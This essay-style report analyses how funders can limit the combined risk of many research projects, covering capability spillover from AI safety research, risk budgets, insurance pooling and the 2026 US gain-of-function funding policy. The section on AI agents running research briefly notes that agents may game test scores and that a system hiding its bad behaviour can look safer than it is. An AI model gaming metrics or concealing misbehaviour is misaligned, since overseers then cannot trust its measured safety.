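The theorems on heavy tails concern separate losses that add up. Spillover is different because all the projects affect the same date, when dangerous AI arrives. A project brings that date forward, perhaps by minutes or perhaps by weeks, and everyone shares the resulting change in risk.

As a rough estimate, suppose 2% of AI researchers work on safety, and each advances capabilities a tenth as much as a researcher working on capabilities. Safety research then accounts for about 0.2% of AI progress, or roughly a week over ten years. If a thousand projects produced that week, each sped up capabilities by about ten minutes on average.

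If each project brings AI forward by about ten minutes, the total effect is easy to predict. With a typical variation of ten minutes per project, a thousand independent projects bring AI forward by a week, give or take about five hours. Funding twice as many projects of the same size doubles the total, while splitting the same money among more projects leaves it unchanged. There is no diversification reversal, because no single project can speed up AI by much.

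If instead each project has a one-in-a-thousand chance of adding a week and otherwise adds nothing, the average is still ten minutes. But a thousand projects now have a 37% chance of causing no speed-up at all and a 26% chance of causing two weeks or more. RLHF suggests that speed-ups could be this uneven, since even Christiano's estimate for ChatGPT is thousands of times the ten-minute average, though RLHF was only part of the reason for ChatGPT's effect.

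Even a very unequal distribution may not be heavy-tailed enough for the reversal. If pushes follow a Pareto distribution with α above 1, the largest one in a thousand supply a share of the total equal to

0.001^(1 − 1/α).

The table compares that share with the effect of splitting a budget among ten projects, using the earlier ratio n^(1−α) for high thresholds.

| Tail exponent α | Share from the top 1 in 1,000 projects | Chance of a very large push after splitting ten ways, relative to one project |
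|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3% | 0.10 |
| 1.5 | 10% | 0.32 |
| 1.2 | 32% | 0.63 |
| 1.11 | 50% | 0.78 |
| 1.05 | 72% | 0.89 |

Even if one project in a thousand supplied half of the total push to capabilities, spreading work across projects could still slightly lower the chance of a very large total. Spreading raises that chance only when α is 1 or less, because the biggest project then keeps a large share however many projects there are. With α at 0.7, the total is on average only about 3.3 times the largest single push. One possible test is to list safety projects by their effect on capabilities and see whether the top project's share shrinks as the list grows.

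No project can speed up AI by more than the time that remains, which is about 156 weeks if dangerous AI is three years away. With ten equal projects and a heavy enough tail, the reversal would then hold only for total speedups of up to about 15 weeks.

This assumes that a smaller grant speeds up capabilities less, but once an idea as useful as RLHF is published, its effect doesn't depend on the size of the grant that funded it. Splitting the budget then raises the risk if small teams are more likely than large ones, per dollar, to find such ideas, and lowers it if they are less likely.

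Data on adoption could help settle which case applies. Researchers could count the safety papers that AI developers cite and identify which methods from them developers use to train their main models. If a handful of papers accounted for nearly all the use, a funder could ignore the spillover from most projects and examine the few that look commercially valuable. However, heavy use does not prove that a paper sped up capabilities much, because developers might soon have found the same method themselves. Companies also keep much of their training secret, so citations would miss some of what they adopt.

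### What researchers and funders say about spillover

Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote the safetywashing study, and his colleagues have argued that safety researchers should avoid raising general capabilities at all. They say researchers should measure a method's effect on both capabilities and safety, and pursue it only if safety improves more than the usual trend would predict. For example, truthfulness combines accuracy, which is a capability, with honesty, which means reporting what the model internally represents as true, so a project can work on honesty alone. Research on defending models against deliberately misleading inputs also meets this standard, because it seldom makes them more accurate.

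The rule is attractive because no one has to estimate how many weeks a project speeds up AI capabilities by. It is less useful when people refuse to buy a product until it is safe, since any successful safety method then makes the product easier to sell. Hendrycks and his colleagues accept this, but consider the effect very small compared with that of direct work on capabilities. They also say that too much sensitivity to such effects would rule out even talking about AI risk, because discussion attracts attention and money to AI.

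*Misalignment or misuse?* suggests a different way to choose projects, which it calls worst-case AI safety. Researchers would look for ways to prevent a takeover without giving people finer control over AI behaviour. The aim is to avoid helping malicious users, but this approach might also reduce spillover into capabilities, because fine control is much of what customers pay for.

A grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund, which supported independent alignment researchers and has since announced its closure, doubted that any work to improve the long-term future could have much more than a 60% or 70% chance of doing good overall. Funding many such projects makes overall harm less likely if their outcomes are independent. For example, if each grant has a 60% chance of doing one unit of good and a 40% chance of doing one unit of harm, a hundred independent grants are expected to do 20 units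 of good on net, with only a 1.7% chance of doing more harm than good.

The same grantmaker explained why this is too comforting. One very bad grant could offset the benefits of all the good ones. The grants also rest on similar beliefs about AI, so they might all speed up capabilities together. If a hundred grants all succeeded or failed together, the chance of overall harm would be 40% again. The fund also had not tracked the harm from its past grants well enough to say which ones had been the worst.

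Another grant evaluator for the fund was less worried, arguing that most capability advances by people concerned about AI safety came from direct work on capabilities rather than safety research, with some applied work on RLHF as the main exception. Refusing a grant could also backfire, because some rejected applicants would take jobs at the companies building the most powerful systems. A funder who considers only a grant's spillover into capabilities overlooks what the researcher would have done without the grant.

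Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, doesn't treat faster progress as purely harmful. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen describe safety as a form of progress that can speed up technology by making it more useful and giving the public reason to accept it. The organisation also funds projects that apply AI to neglected problems, such as vaccine design. Its work on safeguards includes methods, descended from RLHF, for training AI to be helpful, honest and harmless. The essay sets no limit on how far a safety project may raise capabilities.

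Coefficient Giving deliberately supports researchers who disagree with it and with one another. This protects against backing a single mistaken theory of AI safety, but much less against spillover into AI capabilities, because useful methods from rival schools of thought all speed up the same industry.

The view that safety research is too small to matter rests on the kind of calculation that gave one week in ten years. On the earlier figures, a thousand projects that together bring AI forward by a week would add about 0.1 percentage points to the risk of takeover. Their benefits would outweigh this if they lowered the risk from 10% to anything below 9.9%. The field as a whole can easily meet that standard, which is a good reason not to abandon safety research. It is a weaker defence of any particular project, since the average is ten minutes per project but a single one could bring AI forward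 by a month and add little safety.

### When AI agents run the research

AI systems that do research could multiply the number of projects. If each project still brought AI forward by ten minutes, a hundred thousand of them would bring it forward by almost two years. Much of that research would replace human work or repeat other research, so the real figure should be lower. But the argument that safety research is a tiny part of AI research depends on few people doing it, and AI agents could remove that limit.

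The speedups from separate projects might also start to compound instead of adding. Christiano explains that once AI fully automates AI research, better training methods directly produce more and better researchers, who then improve the methods further. If each of a thousand projects speeds up all later research by 0.1%, research becomes twice as fast if the effects add and 2.7 times as fast if they compound. With ten thousand projects, it becomes 11 times as fast if they add and about 22,000 times as fast if they compound. Limits such as computing power would rule out anything like a 22,000-fold speedup, but Christiano thinks the feedback might be strong enough to overcome those limits for a while. He believes that six months of it could bring more algorithmic progress than the whole period since 2017, when researchers introduced the design behind today's language models.

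Automated safety research could also advance capabilities without anyone intending it. People will have to tell the agents what to improve, and test scores are the easiest target to set. If the score rises with general capability, as MT-Bench scores did, the easiest way for an agent to raise it may be to make the model more capable. If thousands of agents are copies of one model, they will tend to choose the same method, so their projects will not be independent.

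Safety research may be harder to automate than capabilities research because it is harder to measure, according to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026). For example, a system that hides its bad behaviour can look safer than it is. This difficulty matters because, according to Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), the hope is that AI systems will work out how to control superintelligent AI while they are rapidly improving. Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping it under control.

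Speeding up both fields can then make things worse, in contrast to the balanced acceleration that Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe. Suppose that, at the pace of human researchers, the work to make a powerful system safe will take ten more years and building the system will take twelve. The safety work would be finished two years before the system. If agents make safety research five times as fast and capability research ten times as fast, the safety work takes two years and the system is built in 1.2, more than nine months before the safety work is finished.

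## How funders can limit the combined risk of their projects

A funder's combined risk depends on the number of projects, the chance that each causes harm, and the size of that harm. Most tools for limiting this risk mainly affect one of these factors, and some require far better estimates than others. Severe harm again means more than a million deaths.

### Excluding the most dangerous projects

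Suppose 95 of a funder's 100 projects each have a 0.001% chance of causing severe harm, and the other five each have a 0.1% chance. The chance that at least one project causes severe harm is 0.59%. Dropping the five riskier projects lowers it to 0.095%, a reduction of 84%, whereas dropping five projects at random would reduce it by about 5% on average. If all the projects are equally valuable, the funder loses 5% of the benefit either way.

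Reviewers can exclude the riskiest projects without knowing whether they carry a 0.1% or a 0.01% chance of disaster, as long as they can tell that the chance is much higher than for the rest. Ritterson and Casagrande's firm could estimate only relative risks for work on influenza and coronaviruses, but those would be enough to decide which projects to exclude.

Reviewers will still make mistakes. If they recognise each dangerous project 80% of the time, they remove about four of the five, and the reduction in risk falls to 67%. If they also misjudge 5% of the safe projects, they reject about five of those, so more than half of the rejected projects are safe. They waste many more safe projects when dangerous projects are rarer. If only five of 10,000 projects were dangerous, the same reviewers would reject about 500 safe projects to catch four dangerous ones.

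A rejected team may find money elsewhere. If half of the excluded projects move to another funder, and a disaster is twice as likely in their new laboratories as it would have been in the old ones, the total risk to the public from the excluded projects doesn't change, even though the first funder's portfolio would look much safer.

Excluding the riskiest projects could also limit capabilities spillover from AI safety research, if a few projects cause most of it. But even after ChatGPT's release, Christiano and Habryka disagreed about how much RLHF had contributed to AI capabilities, so reviewers would struggle to identify such projects from grant applications.

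### A limit on total risk

Even if a funder excludes the riskiest projects, the combined risk grows as it adds safer ones. A thousand projects that each have a 0.001% chance of causing severe harm carry about a 1% chance between them. A funder could therefore limit the total risk. To keep it under 1% across a hundred equally risky projects, each project's risk must stay near 0.01%.

Even if some projects are riskier than others, the funder can add up their probabilities of severe harm and stop adding projects when the sum reaches 1%. The chance of at least one disaster can't exceed that sum, even if the projects share a supplier or a mistaken belief. But several disasters could still happen together.

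A funder that only checks total risk against a limit can also miss an easy improvement. The hundred projects in the exclusion example carry a total risk of 0.59%, so they pass a 1% limit even with all five dangerous projects included. The funder would do better to treat the 1% as a budget and allocate it to the projects that offer the most benefit for the risk. A project with a 0.1% risk uses as much of the budget as a hundred projects at 0.001%, so its expected benefit should be as large as theirs combined.

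All this depends on reviewers being able to tell a 0.01% risk from a 0.1% risk, which they can't do for most dangerous research. Accident records are too short, since ruling out an annual rate above 0.01% would take about 30,000 project-years without a disaster. Model-based estimates disagree too much. By Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures, one laboratory altering influenza viruses for a year would use between 1% and 10% of the risk budget, while by Fouchier's figures, the whole field could work for millions of years without using it up.

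Ord and colleagues' argument implies that reviewers' errors also limit how low a credible risk estimate can be. If reviewers had a 1% chance of overlooking something, and that oversight carried a 1% chance of disaster, the resulting risk would use up a project's entire 0.01% allowance.

Space exploration offers a precedent. In the 1960s COSPAR, the international committee on space research, limited the chance of contaminating Mars with microbes from Earth to one in a thousand over the whole period of early exploration. It divided this allowance among the spacefaring nations, which had to fit their missions within their shares. The calculations depended on the chance that a microbe from Earth would grow on Mars, which nobody could measure. In the 1980s COSPAR largely replaced the probabilities with fixed precautions for each type of mission.

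Funders also have to state the period and the people a limit covers. A limit of 1% a year allows a 26% chance of severe harm over 30 years. If ten funders each keep to 1% a year, the public faces a combined 9.6% chance of severe harm each year.

For capabilities spillover, a funder could set the budget in time instead of probability, for example by allowing its projects to bring powerful AI forward by at most one day in total. A single project that brought it forward by a week would use seven times that budget, so the funder would still have to identify such a project in advance.

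### Moving dangerous work to fewer sites

A funder who wants some dangerous experiments to go ahead can fund them at one or two well-protected sites and spread safe research widely. Better protection lowers the chance of an accident but does not make an escaped virus less deadly.

The case for concentrating risky work in fewer laboratories rests on the cost of protecting each site. Suppose full protection costs $5 million a year per site and cuts the risk there tenfold. Ten laboratories each have a 0.01% annual chance of starting a pandemic, or about 0.1% together, and the funder has $5 million a year for safety. Protecting one laboratory lowers the total to 0.091%. If risk is proportional to hours worked, moving all the work to the protected laboratory lowers it to 0.01%, while moving the work without better safeguards leaves it at about 0.1%.

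Concentrating the dangerous work also creates risks. One faulty filter or careless manager can affect all of it at once, and a thief or malicious employee knows where to find it. With fewer independent teams, there are also fewer people who might notice that an experiment is riskier than its designers think. Location matters too, because a worker infected at a remote site probably meets fewer people than one who lives in a large city.

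Allen Segal, chief strategy officer of the American Society for Microbiology, told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the United States should invest in facilities and training instead of prohibiting research. That money would go further if the research were concentrated in fewer facilities. But it's hard to design training to prevent accidents that nobody can explain, such as most of the infections in the records Klotz obtained.

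Better records would help funders choose sites. In August 2026, NIH (2026), the largest public funder of biomedical research, proposed a biosafety policy covering laboratory work with biohazards at every institution it funds, including projects funded by others. The current rules apply only to research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material, so they may not cover an accident with an unaltered natural virus.

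NIH's draft policy would require institutions to report every incident at the two highest containment levels and every suspected laboratory infection (NIH, 2026). To calculate accident rates from those reports, NIH would also need to know how many hours people work in each laboratory. The public comment period closed on 19 October, and the policy would take effect six months after NIH publishes a final version.

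### Staged funding and restricted release

Funders can also limit the combined risk by paying for projects in stages and reviewing each one after every stage, so that they can stop projects whose dangers they didn't predict at the start. Suppose that halfway through, four of a funder's hundred projects turn out to involve a much more dangerous virus than expected, and that each would carry a 0.1% chance of severe harm if it continued. A review that stops three of the four lowers their combined risk in the second half from about 0.4% to 0.1%.

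Reviewing results to decide whether to halt a project fails if the work produces the danger and the result at the same time. In the ferret experiments, a reviewer could not learn that the altered H5N1 virus spread through the air until the virus existed. Halting the project then could prevent further work and delay publication, but staff would already have handled the virus.

Restricted release deals with the risk that remains after the research succeeds. The funder or journal gives the full method to people who can develop defences and makes everyone else wait. For example, a published method might carry a 0.1% annual chance of causing severe harm through misuse, falling to 0.01% once a treatment exists, and the treatment might take five years to develop.

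| What happens to the method | Chance of severe harm over 50 years |
|---|---|
| Immediate publication, with work on a treatment starting at once | 0.95% |
| Private release to drug developers, with publication after five years | 0.45% |
| Five years of complete secrecy, then publication | 0.90% |

Complete secrecy barely reduces the risk here, because nobody uses the delay to prepare. Private release halves the risk, assuming no drug developer leaks the method. A funder who wants private release has to write it into the grant and find the people who will receive the results before the work starts.

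### Charging research for the risk it creates

Exclusion and limits both require an official to decide how much risk is too much. In *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research*, Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie (2017) proposed putting a price on the risk instead. They observed that the US government's review of gain-of-function research had quantified the risks but only described the benefits, which made the two hard to compare. Under their scheme, assessors estimate only the risk and convert it into money. The funder adds that sum to the project's cost and then judges the project's scientific merit as usual.

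A project with a $1 million grant and a one-in-100-million chance of starting a pandemic that kills 17 million people has an expected toll of 0.17 deaths. At $10 million per life, the figure US agencies use, that toll adds $1.7 million to the grant, for a full cost of $2.7 million. A funder should support the project only if it would do more good than other ways of spending $2.7 million.

The charge also gives the team a financial reason to make its project safer. If the team can halve the risk for less than $850,000, it saves money by doing so. A ban gives no such incentive to a team whose project is already permitted.

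If funders pay a charge for each project's expected harm, a funder who backs a hundred projects pays for the expected harm of all of them. But the charge doesn't cap the chance of disaster, and a rich enough funder could pay to take a very large chance. It also works poorly for extinction risks, because the price would depend almost entirely on how much the assessors valued future generations.

Someone still has to estimate the risk, and estimates differ widely. With a 0.01% annual chance of the same pandemic, the bottom of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range, a laboratory's charge would be $17 billion a year. With Fouchier's estimate, it would be about $5,000. The first charge would end the research, and the second would be a negligible part of a laboratory's budget.

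Farquhar and his co-authors suggested that compulsory liability insurance could supply the estimate of a project's risk, since insurers lose money if they set premiums too low. That is a good argument for ordinary accidents, but most of the loss from a pandemic would fall on someone other than the insurer. Seventeen million deaths at $10 million each come to $170 trillion, more than the world produces in a year. An insurer with $10 billion would go bankrupt and leave the rest unpaid. If the annual risk of such a pandemic were 0.01%, the insurer would expect to pay out $1 million a year, so a premium based on its own losses would understate the expected harm by a factor of 17,000.

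### Why pooling can fail

Insurers normally share large risks. But for Pareto losses with α of 1 or less, the reversal theorem implies that an insurer that swaps half of its own loss for half of someone else's is more likely to face a large bill.

*Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (Chen, Embrechts and Wang) shows that when every participant in a market starts with one Pareto loss with an infinite mean, nobody shares, because each is better off keeping its own. A deal becomes possible if an outsider with no such losses accepts part of one for a fee. Governments could be that outsider for research, but a pandemic would cut their tax revenue just when the claims arrived.

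Real losses are capped, so pooling can be harmful in a small pool but useful in a large one. Suppose each insurer covers one project with a 1% chance of an accident and α equal to 0.5. An accident costs between 1 and 150 units, and an insurer fails if it has to pay more than 10.

| Insurers sharing equally | Chance that each insurer fails |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32% |
| 2 | 0.45% |
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 20 | 0.03% |

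With ten members, one accident at the cap costs each insurer 15 units, which ruins them all. With twenty members, it costs each insurer 7.5 units, so they fail only if two or more accidents happen. Sharing becomes worthwhile once the pool has fifteen members.

Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden (2009) described a trap of this kind in *Nondiversification Traps in Catastrophe Insurance Markets*. In their model, losses are heavy-tailed and insurers have limited liability. The market could absorb the risk, but no insurer wants to be among the first few to share it, so insurers may offer no cover. They concluded that a central agency might have to get enough insurers to join together.

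Even a central agency would need enough independent risks to pool, but few laboratories study the transmission of altered influenza. Their premiums would also add little to a fund that could pay for a pandemic.

### The 2026 US policy

The US government has chosen exclusion. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July and released on 28 July, bans federal funding for what it calls dangerous gain-of-function research. A project falls under the ban if it could have serious consequences for society and if it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes:

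- making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms, built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules
- weakening people's immunity or a vaccine's effect against it
- making it resistant to treatment or harder to detect
- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible to it
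- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

Projects that merely could produce one of these outcomes go to a new review board that serves all federal agencies. The researcher and a university committee first assess the project's risks and benefits and write a plan to keep it out of the banned category. The board then advises the funding agency, normally within 90 days. If the board and the agency each wrongly approve 10% of dangerous projects, and their mistakes are independent, both will approve only 1% of them.

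Under the policy, the board judges proposals one at a time, with no limit on how many potentially dangerous projects agencies may fund or on their combined risk. If the board cleared a hundred projects that each had a 0.05% chance of causing severe harm, the chance of at least one disaster would be 4.9%.

The policy also sets no numerical threshold for any one project. A project counts as potentially dangerous if experts would expect a listed outcome with "non-trivial likelihood". This refers to the likelihood that an experiment will produce a more dangerous agent, not that the agent will escape. A project could therefore receive the same classification whether its laboratory has excellent or poor containment. Differences in safety would count only later, in the risk-benefit assessment.

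The board would still be well placed to track the total. It will see potential cases from every agency, and it must publish a yearly report on its recommendations. Universities that receive federal money must also tell their main funding agency each year about dangerous or potentially dangerous projects that others pay for. Even rough estimates of relative risk would let the board identify the few projects that account for most of the danger.

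Enforcement depends largely on researchers' own statements. Applicants must attest whether their work falls into either category. The board may audit up to 25% of the negative answers each year, but the policy sets no minimum. If the board audited a random 25%, a single false statement would have a 75% chance of escaping audit, and a university that made ten would have about a 6% chance of escaping every audit. Agencies must also check the statements on every proposal they consider funding.

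Purely computational work is exempt from the ban unless it involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concern. The rules apply once a team plans to make the agent it has designed. A federally funded team could therefore design a more dangerous virus on a computer and publish the design, although the policy recognises that information can itself be a hazard. According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), the White House will convene a group to monitor work that combines biology and AI.

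Checks on who buys synthetic DNA would reduce the chance that a reader builds such a virus. Nextgov reports that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed an open letter in June asking Congress to require these checks. The policy advises journals to consider stricter review for papers on potentially dangerous work, but following this advice is voluntary.

### Supporters, critics and delays

Jay Bhattacharya, the director of NIH, defended the policy by arguing that some research is too risky to pursue and that funders should answer for the risks they take. He also argued that agencies would no longer assess their own work. Under the earlier system, agencies decided which experiments needed closer review. Reason (2025) reports that the previous federal panel examined only a handful of experiments and let almost all of them go ahead unchanged. The experiments may have been acceptable or the review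 may have been weak, but the small number of referrals suggests that agencies rarely asked for a second opinion.

The new board will be only partly independent, because the funding agencies will set it up and officials will sit on it alongside outside experts. According to Reason, placing oversight outside the department that pays for the research would need an act of Congress.

ASM supports strong oversight but thinks this policy goes too far. It describes the definitions as broad, the line between dangerous and potentially dangerous research as ambiguous, and the penalties as high (ASM, 2026). A university or researcher that breaks the rules can lose current federal funding and become ineligible for life sciences grants for up to five years. Failing to recognise and report an unexpected dangerous result can bring the same penalties. Universities therefore have good reason to send the board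 many safe projects, since wrongly deciding that a project needs no review can lose them up to five years of grants, while an unnecessary review takes a few months.

In *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026), Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, said she thought the policy was meant to discourage all kinds of infectious disease research. Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter controls, said agencies could apply it in ways that range "from too permissive to too restrictive". Both criticisms follow from the lack of a numerical threshold, since experts who disagree by a factor of millions about accident rates are unlikely to agree on what "non-trivial" means.

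The projects on hold show how broad an exclusion can become. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of Reardon's full article, reports that NIH paused 40 projects in 2025 as possible gain-of-function research and that about half concern tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it, so an escape is much less likely to start a pandemic than an escape of altered influenza. Some of the others study antibodies and don't use pathogens directly. Pausing such work gives up benefits without removing much risk of severe harm.

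Infection-control specialists were divided in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026). Shahbaz Salehi, who runs infection prevention at a California hospital, argued that ending research on dangerous pathogens would weaken preparation for outbreaks. Brenna Doran, a consultant, asked what gap another oversight committee would fill. Vangie Dennis, also a consultant, approved of the emphasis on lowering risk while continuing to support science.

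Agencies had 90 days to create the review board and 120 days to issue guidance to universities. Counting from the policy's date, those deadlines fell on 18 October and 17 November. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, counts from its release, which gives 26 October and 25 November. All these dates had passed by early December, but agencies do not appear to have named the board's members or published the guidance. Universities have until January 2027 to set up their own review committees.

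NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps potentially dangerous projects on hold until the agency has its own rules in place. The pause limits the projects' combined risk, though laboratories may still be storing the pathogens. It applies as strictly to the tuberculosis projects as to those on pandemic viruses.
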